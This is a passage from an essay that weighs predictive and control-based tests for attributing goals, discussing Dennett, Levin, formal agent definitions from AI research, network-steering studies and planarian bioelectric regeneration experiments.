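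The difference is inside the machine. If an engineer deletes an entry, the machine has no reply there, whereas a gardener who forgets the word "secateurs" asks for the clippers instead. To turn the machine's love of roses into indifference by changing its insides, someone would have to rewrite every entry that the love affects, because the machine doesn't store it in any one place. A user relying on a goal model may also come up with a remark that nobody has typed before, but the machine's reply will always be one that the programmers wrote.

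Dennett argued that only a system with a complex internal structure could be predictable from its goals on a large scale. Block's lookup table is a counterexample only if this claim covers systems that are imaginable but couldn't exist. Dennett can also reply that the table's sensible replies came from the programmers, who had to think of them all. Levin has fewer grounds to object, because according to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, neither what a system is made of nor how it came about is a definitive guide to its agency. If talking is the best way to get results from the table, he should place it near the human end of his axis. He could object that the table can't cope when entries go missing, but that would give its inner workings more weight than he usually allows.

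The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and acts like a person's but has a radio in its head instead of a brain. A computer on Mars receives what the eyes and ears pick up and sends back instructions for every movement. The computer works from a stored list, much like Block's machine. The difference the radio makes is easier to see if a person, Ann, controls the body instead of the computer.

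Ann steers a puppet by radio to a shop to buy cheese. The puppet passes the predictive test, since we can tell where it is going from what it seems to want. Attributing a goal to it also helps us find at least one intervention that works, because a false shop sign will fool it. But stuffing the puppet with cheese to satisfy its apparent want won't stop it from going to the shop, because Ann will still be hungry. Paying Ann to go home or jamming the radio will stop it, but neither idea would occur to someone who located the goal in the puppet.

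The distance between Ann and the puppet would not trouble Dennett. In his story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons remove his brain and keep it in a vat, from which it controls his body by radio. He could say that Ann and the puppet together are the agent. Levin could say the same, and his test has the advantage of helping to establish it. Forecasts of the puppet's walk are equally good wherever we locate the goal, but finding out which bribes work soon reveals Ann's involvement.

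Okasha describes a natural case that is close to a puppet. A parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass each evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. A goal model of the ant predicts its foraging but doesn't explain the climbing. Crediting the fluke with a goal explains the climbing and suggests an intervention, keeping sheep off that grass while the ants are up there.

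Bourrat and Barron would ask separately whether something is a candidate for having goals and whether it helps to explain it by goals. To answer the first question, they ask whether it could keep itself going if someone isolated it and put it back at random in its normal surroundings. Most organisms could, and so could many cells, but an organ would die unless a surgeon reconnected it. Explaining something by goals can help even if it fails this test. The puppet, like an organ, is useful to describe by its goals but can't manage without Ann. The test also counts against most tissues, which Levin and Dennett called agents, though a goal model of a tissue could still be useful.

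### Small signals, large results

An intervention can also work when the experimenter can't predict the details of the result. Levin's laboratory at Tufts University uses the word "bioprompting" for simple signals that get living things to do something complicated. For instance, a wasp embryo sends signals that make a plant's leaf cells build a gall, a structure unlike the leaf. The laboratory also describes electrical signals in animal tissue that amount to "build whatever goes here" and carry almost no information about how to do it. An experimenter can use such a signal to control whether a tail grows without being able to work out the tail's anatomy from the signal. Knowing the genes wouldn't be enough either. Even with the complete genomes of a frog and an axolotl, nobody can predict whether an embryo made from both kinds of cell will have legs.

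This case still involves some prediction. Someone who sends the signal because they want a tail is predicting a tail, though not its bones and muscles. The first person to send the signal and get a tail was surprised by the result, so they didn't control it. To bring about a chosen outcome reliably, a person has to be able to predict it in as much detail as they chose it.

It also doesn't follow that the tissue had a goal. Someone who can't read music can get a whole sonata from a player piano by pulling a lever, because the sonata is already on the paper roll. If a hammer is missing, the piano doesn't sound the note some other way, and it plays to the end regardless of what is happening around it.

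Levin's laboratory accepts this point. It says that complexity unfolding from simple rules requires no ideas from the study of behaviour, and it distinguishes this from cases in which cells do something new to reach the same result after a disturbance. Levin's 2022 paper likewise separates systems that respond to arguments from those that signals merely trigger. So to find out whether a leaf has the goal of building a gall, an experimenter would have to damage a gall halfway through its growth and see whether the cells replace what was lost. Dennett would want to know the same thing, because a goal model and a player-piano model of the leaf predict different results.

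Set side by side, the verdicts conflict less than one might expect:

| System | Predictive test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball on a path of least action | Fails: Newton's laws do as well | Fails |
| Animal as fitness maximiser | Passes in familiar conditions | Often fails for one animal, can pass for a population |
| Lookup-table machine | Passes | Passes at the keyboard, fails inside the case |
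| Puppet | Passes | Passes in part, and better for Ann and puppet together |
| Leaf that builds a gall | Passes only if the cells correct for damage | The same, since a trigger alone isn't enough |

In most rows, the disagreement goes away once somebody specifies which interventions or which system they mean. It is harder to resolve when the system has a view about being controlled.

### Agents that notice and resist

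If the control test measures how easily someone can bring about a chosen outcome in an agent, it can rank a gullible agent above a more careful one. A shop assistant tells two customers that a sofa is half price until six o'clock. One believes it and buys the sofa. The other has seen the same sign every week since March and leaves. The first customer does better on the control test, although the second remembers more, looks further ahead and guards her own interests more carefully. Similarly, a rat that has learned to avoid baited traps is harder to steer with bait than one that hasn't.

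The control test can partly accommodate this, because it measures whether a goal model gives *more* control than its rivals do. If the assistant had understood what the second customer wanted, he could have offered her a fair price, which he could not have worked out from a model of her muscles. A good goal model would also have predicted her resistance.

Some agents want to be unpredictable. Suppose Beth and a guesser each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Beth pays the guesser £1, and if they differ, the guesser pays her £1. Beth's safest strategy is to choose heads or tails at random, with equal probability, so that no guess does better than any other. As long as she does this, a model that treats her as pursuing a goal predicts her next choice no better than a model that treats her as a tossed coin. She fails the predictive test because she pursues her goal so well, and nobody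 can steer her next move either.

The difference appears when the payoff changes. Suppose Beth now pays £2 when both coins show heads, and the other stakes stay the same. If she shows heads a fraction *q* of the time, a guesser who always plays heads wins an average of 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 pounds a round. One who always plays tails wins (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. Beth is safest when these are equal, which happens when *q* is 2/5. If she reasons perfectly, she will drop from 50 per cent heads to 40 per cent, while a tossed coin would stay at 50. The goal model predicts this shift, and whoever sets the stakes gains a little control over Beth even though she is trying to prevent it. Real players won't hit 40 per cent exactly, but any consistent move in that direction is evidence that Beth cares about the money.

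Levin replies more generally that control is the wrong aim near the human end of his axis, where his laboratory instead recommends a "bi-directional, rich relationship." The laboratory says it has so far worked mostly on the opposite end, where it is trying to convince people that cells and tissues might be intelligent at all.

This is a sensible way to treat people, but it changes the test. Someone who tries to persuade a friend and ends up persuaded instead has failed to bring about the outcome they chose, even if they were right to treat the friend as having aims and reasons. If such conversations count in favour of a goal model, Levin needs a standard of success other than achieving the chosen outcome, and "rich" isn't a standard that two observers could apply and compare results on.

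His distinction between arguments and triggers may be more useful. We could ask what influences someone rather than how much we can influence them. A person might hear a good argument and a bad one for the same conclusion, equally loud and flattering. If they accept both, they are easy to control, but a model of them as something that responds to flattery would work as well as one that gives them goals. Someone who accepts only the good argument is harder to control, but we can learn something from the goal model, with its beliefs and reasons, that we can't learn from the flattery model.

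## Formal definitions of an agent built on each test

AI researchers would like to use a computer to test what goals a system has before they give it anything important to do, because the system acquires its goals in training and nobody writes them down. Since 2018, several groups have defined the predictive test, or something like the control test, mathematically. To do so, they had to settle details that Dennett and Levin could leave open, such as which rival models to consider and which variables an investigator may change.

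### Weighing agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a record of what a system sensed and did at each step. A *device* explanation is a rule that gives the system's next action, or the probability of each action, directly from what it has sensed and done so far. An *agent* explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action for reaching it.

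The observer works out how probable the record would be if the system were a device, averaging over all the devices under consideration, and does the same for agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent and M_device are the two averages.

Suppose a mouse passes ten junctions and turns toward the smell of cheese at every one. If it is an agent that wants cheese and makes a mistake one time in ten, the probability of this record is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it is instead a device that turns left or right at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If these are the only two explanations and they start out equally likely, the probability that the mouse is an agent is 99.7 per cent. But if the alternative is a device that turns toward the smell nine times in ten, both explanations fit the record equally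 well and the probability falls to 50 per cent.

The answer therefore depends on which devices the observer considers and how much weight each one gets. In the most general version, Orseau and colleagues give a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This favours a goal model when the goal has a short description and the mechanism has a long one. Their example is part of the Go program AlphaGo, a network that picks a move without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent only requires stating the goal of winning at Go.

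However, a general program for working out the best way to reach any goal is itself a device. Once an observer includes it, every agent has an equivalent device that is longer only by the length of that program, so an agent's advantage over devices can never exceed a fixed margin. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^−2ℓ. They offer this as one possible correction, and Dennett's account doesn't specify how large it should be.

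The experiments used a simpler version. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the square in front and the last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the triangle's moves, so the explanation with the lower value is preferred.

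| What the triangle does | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1 when it takes the direct route to a balloon and nearly 100,000 to 1 when it takes the clumsy route, because a longer journey provides more evidence.

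The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals on the way. With a single fixed goal, its loss as an agent would have been 92.1, and it would have been classed as a device. The formula gives the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither an agent nor a device describes it well, because those are the only two options.

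### Scoring goals against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but calculates a score instead of a probability. The investigator provides a causal model of the situation, says which variables are the system's decisions, and proposes a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The score is how much better than chance this utility function predicts the decisions.

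By itself, a utility function predicts only what a perfect agent would do. To allow for mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could have. For each level they take the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that is as random as possible while still achieving it. If there are two actions, worth +1 and −1, these policies choose the better one with probability

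e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0, the policy is a coin toss. When β is about 0.69, it chooses the better action 80 per cent of the time, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The investigator picks the β that best predicts what the system really does. The score for one decision, in bits, is then

average of log₂(probability the policy gave to the action taken) − log₂(1 ÷ number of actions)

and the scores for several decisions add up.

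For example, a mouse might see cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it always goes toward the cheese, the best policy gives each of its actions a probability of 1, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½, or one bit. If it moves at random, it scores zero. If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, because a negative β predicts its actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a minus sign.

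Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a windy grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side. As they made the policies more random, the scores fell toward zero. Scores for the assigned goal also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the policies remained perfect. A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

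Unlike the measure of Orseau and colleagues, this one only requires the goal model to beat chance. The rule "turn toward the smell" reduced the mouse's probability of being an agent from 99.7 to 50 per cent on their measure, but the mouse's score on this one stays at one bit. Because the score ignores other models, it can't distinguish a goal model that predicts something new from one that doesn't, such as the lectern's supposed desire.

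The measure also handles false beliefs poorly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes the same mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero whether it searches every corner or falls asleep. Someone using Dennett's strategy would say that the searching mouse wants cheese and wrongly believes there is some. The score doesn't account for that belief, because it depends on what the mouse's actions would really achieve.

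A system may also want something but lack the ability to get it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioural measures in general, and recommends examining a model's internal states as well as its actions. Tom Everitt, who worked on the 2024 measure, and other colleagues have since proposed measuring an agent's abilities, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could have done with them. This would account for a mouse's weakness, but not for its false beliefs about the cheese.

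### Predictions in new circumstances

MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies only to the circumstances in which they calculated it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the grid. To calculate the score, the investigator must know what would happen if the system acted differently, which observation alone may not reveal. But the score doesn't measure how the system would respond if the grid changed.

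The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a more general objection in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an AI Alignment Forum post that sets out Dennett's view. Shah accepted the view as an account of what people mean by an agent, but said that arguments that AI might be dangerous concern how it will behave in new situations. In his view, a goal model's past success in predicting a system's behavior doesn't explain why it should keep working in those situations, especially when it predicts that the system will cause human extinction.

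The post's pseudonymous author replied that one could also require the goal model to work in new circumstances. People would need further assumptions about how the system works inside to build such a model. Shah agreed.

The objection applies to any model fitted to a record, including a mechanistic one. But it is a particular problem for goals, because two different goals can fit everything observed so far. A mouse that has always found its cheese in the north-east corner may be seeking the cheese or the corner, and nobody can tell which until the cheese is moved. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system's behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work.

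### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already used intervention to define an agent, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a definition like Orseau and colleagues' could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system does and not what it would have done in other circumstances.

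Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with 90 per cent probability and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it tries to go left.

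If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, trying to go right gives it only a 30 per cent chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that knows about the ice should therefore try to go left, away from where the cheese probably is. It should also try to go left if the ice stays as it was but someone usually puts the cheese on the left. If the mouse changes its policy in these ways, it is an agent.

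Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments with two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens in a single trial, such as which way the mouse tries to go and where it ends up. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes an object-level variable. *Mechanism variables* describe how each object-level variable depends on its causes. They include the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's policy. Putting sand on the ice permanently, and letting the mouse get used to it over many trials, changes a mechanism variable.

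The first step is to find which variables affect which others. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair gives a causal diagram. If the mouse's policy responds to the chance of slipping and to the position of the cheese, the diagram has arrows from both to the policy.

The experimenter then has to separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter now gives it cheese in nine trials out of ten, wherever it ends up. If the mouse wants only cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Finally, the experimenter checks whether the mouse adapts *because* adapting helps. If its choices no longer affect anything that follows, perhaps because the experimenter carries it to a random square, it has no reason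 to keep adjusting them, so a variable that keeps responding anyway doesn't count as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Each agent must choose perfectly in every situation the experimenter sets up, which means it must know about every change, and it must break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. A real mouse would not meet the conditions for agents, and most laboratories would not meet the condition for experimenters. The procedure also can't separate two agents with the same goal, so it treats a robot that wants only what its owner wants as part of the owner.

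MacDermott, who had worked on both papers, later pointed out with colleagues that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent if the investigator calls the position of the cheese a mechanism, but not if the investigator calls it an object-level variable, even though the mouse and the cheese are the same in both cases. The label isn't wholly arbitrary. In Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated trials, a mechanism is something that stays changed long enough for the mouse to adapt to it, but someone still has to decide how much time the mouse gets to adapt.

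*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes experiments in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it had the water as a goal. If it keeps going there, they call the behaviour a habit. A record of the rat's route before the water moved might look the same in either case.

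### Trained systems that no longer learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some outcomes of its actions, and the system usually stops learning when training ends. If someone later changes what its actions do, its policy stays the same, so it generally isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But the trained system and its training process together are an agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This fits Dennett's appeal to designers and natural selection.

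*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Surprisingly, under this definition a program that plays a game brilliantly after its training has ended would not count as an agent, while a mediocre program that is still learning could. Some systems may still count as agents after training because they can adapt without more of it. If a language model reads that the left button now opens the right-hand door, it may press the other button even though its weights have not changed.

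Researchers can still intervene on a trained system by changing its internal states, as several studies have done. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The researchers identified 11 channels, or sets of internal signals, that seemed to track the cheese's position, and edited these signals to send the network to a square of their choice.

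The researchers measured success by how strongly the network favoured the path to the chosen square, where 1 meant it was certain to take that path. Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all the squares in the mazes, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so they concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

This passes something like the control test, since the researchers used the idea that the network was looking for cheese to decide what to look for and how to use what they found. But the edit resembles holding a candle to a thermostat more than turning its dial, because the network may still have been after cheese and had false information about where it was. The best way to control the network also required no knowledge of its insides, since anyone who guessed that it wanted cheese could have moved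 the cheese.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to the plans of a network that pushes boxes to targets and normally takes the shorter of two routes. The researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to read from the network's internal signals where it was going to move and push boxes. They then added the corresponding signals to make it represent avoiding the short route and setting off along the long one. This steered its behaviour for entire episodes. The edits changed only how the network would reach its goal.

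The edits in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) come closer to changing a goal. The system moves toward places whose internal representation resembles that of its goal. When the researchers gave a patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the system often detoured into the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one room the opposite of the goal's representation, and the system found ways round that room. They call these experiments preliminary, but they did find an internal quantity that guided the system's behaviour, and changing it changed the behaviour.

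*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a result that seems to conflict with the maze research. The study trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These programs did no better than chance. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That is a good reason not to expect one method of finding goals to work on every network. But the maze researchers examined the signals inside one particular network while it ran, and found something they could use.

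### One behaviour, many goals

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs an observer *could* consistently ascribe to a system, whereas the definitions above each give a verdict or a score. The paper supplies the definitions and proofs for companion work in which they showed that every system has at least one such interpretation.

They represent a system's behaviour as a *transducer*, which assigns a probability to each possible output and becomes a new transducer after producing an output and receiving an input. It therefore specifies how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, including those nobody has tried. The observer pairs it with a *teleo-environment*, which takes the system's actions and returns what the system senses, along with a hidden signal for success. The teleo-environment represents the world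 as the system supposedly believes it to be, and what the system supposedly wants. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the observer may ascribe those beliefs and that goal to the system. That world need not match the real one, so an observer can also ascribe beliefs and a goal to a mouse that looks for cheese where there is none.

Usually, many teleo-environments fit the same system. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step but can't observe the result. Action A will bring another success if the first step succeeded, but only action B will bring one if it failed. If the system's goal is to succeed at least once, it should choose B, because A would help only if it had already succeeded.

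An observer who sees the system choose B could say that it thinks it has probably succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding twice, or that it is certain it failed and wants to succeed now. McGregor and colleagues show that descriptions of both kinds are always available. The two descriptions attribute very different beliefs to the system but predict the same behaviour. Someone who hoped to steer the system by correcting its mistaken certainty would be trying to correct a belief that it doesn't have under an equally accurate description.

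McGregor and colleagues prove that any system whose behaviour involves no randomness is the only optimal solution to some problem. One can always say the system believes that any departure from what it does would permanently ruin its chances. They call this a "no-go theorem" for the idea that an observer could identify agents by some distinctive behaviour, and they say the approach of Orseau and colleagues has to overcome it.

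Any device can be described as having the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. Orseau and colleagues reasonably handle this problem by giving long descriptions little weight. Describing the goal of making 10,000 particular moves takes about as long as listing the moves, so ascribing that goal to a device is no better than saying that it simply makes them. MacDermott and colleagues deal with the same problem by letting investigators exclude the system's own actions from the things it might want. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't rank descriptions as better or worse, and that such a ranking is a crucial part of Dennett's idea.

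The theorem also implies that testing the system in new situations can't narrow the choice to a single goal model, because a transducer already includes the response to every possible input. These tests can rule out particular models, like the one in which the mouse wants the north-east corner. But to choose among the rest, an investigator needs to prefer simpler goals or look inside the system.

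### The thermostat and the timer

We can calculate MacDermott and colleagues' score for the thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees and for the timer that replays the thermostat's log. We treat the heater as either on or off for each minute, and set the utility to +1 if the room moves toward 20 degrees and −1 if it moves away.

| Definition | Thermostat | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues, identical nights | About even | About even |
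| Orseau and colleagues, window open | About even | Device |
| MacDermott and colleagues, identical nights | 1 bit a minute | 1 bit a minute |
| MacDermott and colleagues, window open | 1 bit a minute | 0.08 bits a minute |
| Kenton and colleagues, device alone | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, with its makers | Agent | Probably an agent |
| McGregor and colleagues | Many possible goals | Many possible goals |

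Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the device description, "heat when it's cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near 20". On identical nights, the timer leaves the same record of temperatures and heating as the thermostat, so it must get the same probability of being an agent. When the window opens, the timer's behaviour no longer fits the goal of 20 degrees, but it exactly fits a device that repeats Monday's log.

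With the window open, the timer's room cools to around 10 degrees, so the right choice is to heat it every minute. The timer does so a third of the time. Its score is 1 − H(⅓), or 0.08 bits, using the same H as for Dennett's noisy pictures. The timer earns even this small score for moving the room *away* from 20 degrees. The thermostat still scores a full bit, since a simple mechanical rule that predicts it equally well doesn't lower its score.

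Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. It wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Presumably the same is true of the timer and whoever chose the log.

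Kenton and colleagues could argue that the thermostat doesn't adapt to the open window, because its policy is still to heat the room when it is below 20 degrees, even though it runs the heater twice as much. If we instead treat the share of the night that the heater runs as a single decision, that decision does respond to the window, but it fails the check on whether the system adapts because adapting helps. Suppose we cut the wire to the heater and control the room's temperature by other means. The thermostat will call for heat all night if we hold the room at 15 degrees, and never if we hold it at 25. Its calls make no difference in either case, so a person who knew about the cut wire would have no reason to make them.

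Kenton and colleagues' definition is therefore stricter than the control test, which the thermostat passes. None of these definitions measures how much work a goal model saves someone who wants a particular result, which is Levin's main concern. The nearest idea Kenton and colleagues discuss is Alex Flint's "redirectability". They doubt it could identify decisions, because changing almost any variable will change the outcome.

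One could meet that objection by also requiring that the system still reach its new outcome when disturbed. If someone sets the thermostat to 23 degrees and then opens the window, the room still ends up at 23. They could also get the timer's room to 23 by running the heater for longer each hour, but if they then opened the window, the room would cool to 11.5 degrees and stay there.

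## Whether goal models led to new interventions in regeneration research

The formal definitions of an agent can only evaluate a goal model on tests that somebody has already thought of, whereas the discovery test favors goal models that lead people to think of new ones. Levin's main evidence comes from animals that rebuild their bodies. He argues that biologists had no reason to try some important experiments because they saw a body only as the product of its genes and molecules.

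To tell whether a goal model led to an experiment, we need to know not only that the experiment worked but who proposed it and why, and whether someone with a mechanistic model would have had an equally good reason to try it. The results also differ in how much they reveal about goals. A tissue may recover from a perturbation, work toward a new state after a goal-changing intervention, or merely respond to a trigger, as a player piano does.

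Most of these experiments involve voltage. The inside of a living cell is usually more negative than the outside, and the cell controls this difference by letting ions (charged atoms) through channels in its membrane. Neighbouring cells also exchange ions through openings called gap junctions, so a tissue can hold a pattern of voltages that spans many cells.

### Flatworms that keep growing two heads

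A planarian is a flatworm about a centimetre long. If someone cuts off its head and tail, the middle piece grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues kept nearly 600 such pieces for three days in water with a trace of octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions, then moved them to plain spring water. Three weeks after the cut, 25 per cent had a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear shape. The worms were clones, so genetic differences can't explain why some grew two heads.

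Octanol washes out of a worm within a day, but its effect lasted. When the researchers cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left them in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. A 2010 study from Levin's laboratory, by Oviedo and colleagues, had already shown that the two-headed form can be permanent. It used pieces from just in front of the tail, and all of them grew two heads.

In 2017, Durant and colleagues discovered that octanol had affected even the treated worms that looked normal. They had at first assumed that the drug had failed on these worms, but when they cut 155 of them again in plain water, 23 per cent grew two heads, which pieces of that size from untreated worms never do. With a second dose of octanol, the rate was similar, at 24.5 per cent of 439 worms.

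The researchers then looked for signs of the change in worms that had not yet been recut. In samples of five to thirteen animals, the normal-looking worms had the same head tissue, tail tissue and gene activity as untreated ones. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that their tails were electrically less negative than an ordinary worm's tail, and in this respect resembled heads. The dye shows only the worm's outermost layers, and the measurements focused on worms that went on to grow two heads. They don't show that the dye can distinguish these worms from treated worms that would grow a normal tail.

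Finally, Durant and colleagues tried to undo the change. They cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that makes planarian cells more electrically negative. Of 102 worms, 34 per cent grew back with one head, and these kept that form through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms given only the solvent stayed two-headed. The drug also worked on the normal-looking worms, and only 1 in 100 of them then grew two heads.

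### A new target or a lost one

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* treats such results as a change of setpoint in an animal whose parts are otherwise standard. Levin compares them to something deer farmers have long known. If a stag injures an antler at a particular spot, the antlers of later years can grow an extra branch at the same spot, although the injured antler fell off long ago. (The farmers noticed this without any theory of anatomical goals.)

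The two-headed worms do more than respond to a trigger, because they return to the two-headed form after further damage. But this alone doesn't show that they store a target for the whole body. A local rule could produce the same result if each bit of tissue only registers the direction of the nearest head, then grows a head at a wound facing that way and a tail at a wound facing the other way. In the middle piece of a two-headed worm, both wounds face where a head was, so both would grow heads.

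Cutting a two-headed worm in half across the middle would distinguish these explanations. Each half would have a head at one end and a wound at the other. Under the local rule, each half should grow a tail at the wound and become a normal worm. If the worm has a two-headed target, each half should grow a second head instead. Durant and colleagues report that the two-headed form also recurs after the worms split on their own, which is how they usually reproduce. This counts against the local rule if each piece kept one head.

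The normal-looking worms fit the idea of a new target less well. Each time the researchers cut them, about a quarter grew two heads, and even neighbouring pieces of one worm could turn out differently. Nearly all of them should have grown two heads if their target were a two-headed body, and hardly any if it were an ordinary body.

Durant and colleagues explain the ratio by supposing that a signal normally passes from the head toward the tail and keeps the tail end from becoming a head. Octanol interrupts this signal, and the altered voltage in the new tail then prevents the signal from recovering. When the worm is cut again, the processes that build heads and tails compete at each wound, and chance partly determines the outcome. On this account, the worms have lost a reliable target without acquiring a new one.

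The same kind of treatment had a different effect on another species of flatworm. These worms grew heads shaped like those of related species, but the change was temporary, according to Neuroscience News' *Biologists Induce Flatworms to Grow Heads and Brains of Other Species*. They seem to have recovered from a perturbation, with their original target intact. An experimenter who looked only at the first new heads could not have known whether the treatment had changed that target.

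### Why anyone blocked the gap junctions

The idea of using gap junctions to alter a worm's heads came from a mechanistic puzzle. When someone cuts a planarian in two, cells that were neighbours build a head on one side of the cut and a tail on the other. Nogi and Levin (2005), in *Characterization of innexin gene expression and functional roles of gap-junctional communication*, reasoned that signals from distant parts of the body might explain the difference. Gap junctions could carry such signals, so blocking them would test the idea. This reasoning requires that cells receive information about their position, but not that the worm has a goal.

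The electrical approach was not new either. Durant and colleagues quote the biologist T. H. Morgan, who had suggested long before that the difference between a worm's two ends might be electrical. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams controlled which end of a regenerating planarian became the head by applying electrical signals, as *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism for Ion Channel and Stem Cell Research* recounts.

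Other biologists produced two-headed worms by studying genes. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* summarises the standard molecular account, in which a group of signals called Wnt promotes tails and a head can form where other molecules inhibit those signals. Reducing beta-catenin, a protein that relays Wnt signals, also produces extra heads. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (Durant, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) describes further drugs with a similar effect. A laboratory that tried enough compounds could therefore have found one that produces two-headed worms without any theory of what the worm was trying to build.

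The decision to recut the normal-looking worms is better evidence for Levin. Durant and colleagues were testing the hypothesis that voltage patterns act as a memory of the shape to rebuild, which they call the "target morphology". Like a thermostat's setpoint, a target can differ from the system's present state, so thinking of worms this way gives a researcher a reason to ask what a normal-looking one would build if it were cut again. Durant and colleagues say that every laboratory, including their own, had previously counted such worms as unaffected.

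A mechanistic model could also have prompted this experiment, since a pharmacologist might well have recut the worms to look for delayed effects of the drug. But nobody seems to have done so, and the idea of a hidden target made the experiment more appealing. It also made it reasonable to hope that one treatment could permanently restore the one-headed form. The choice of drug was based on the mechanism, because Levin's laboratory already knew that SCH-28080 made planarian cells more negative and prevented head growth.

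Mechanistic models have also led to new experiments on these worms. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, simulated how the body transports the substances that tell tissues where they are. They used the simulation to predict how often pieces cut in new ways would grow the wrong end, then made the cuts and found the predictions accurate. Levin was one of the researchers, so his laboratory uses both kinds of model.

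### Displaced faces and extra eyes

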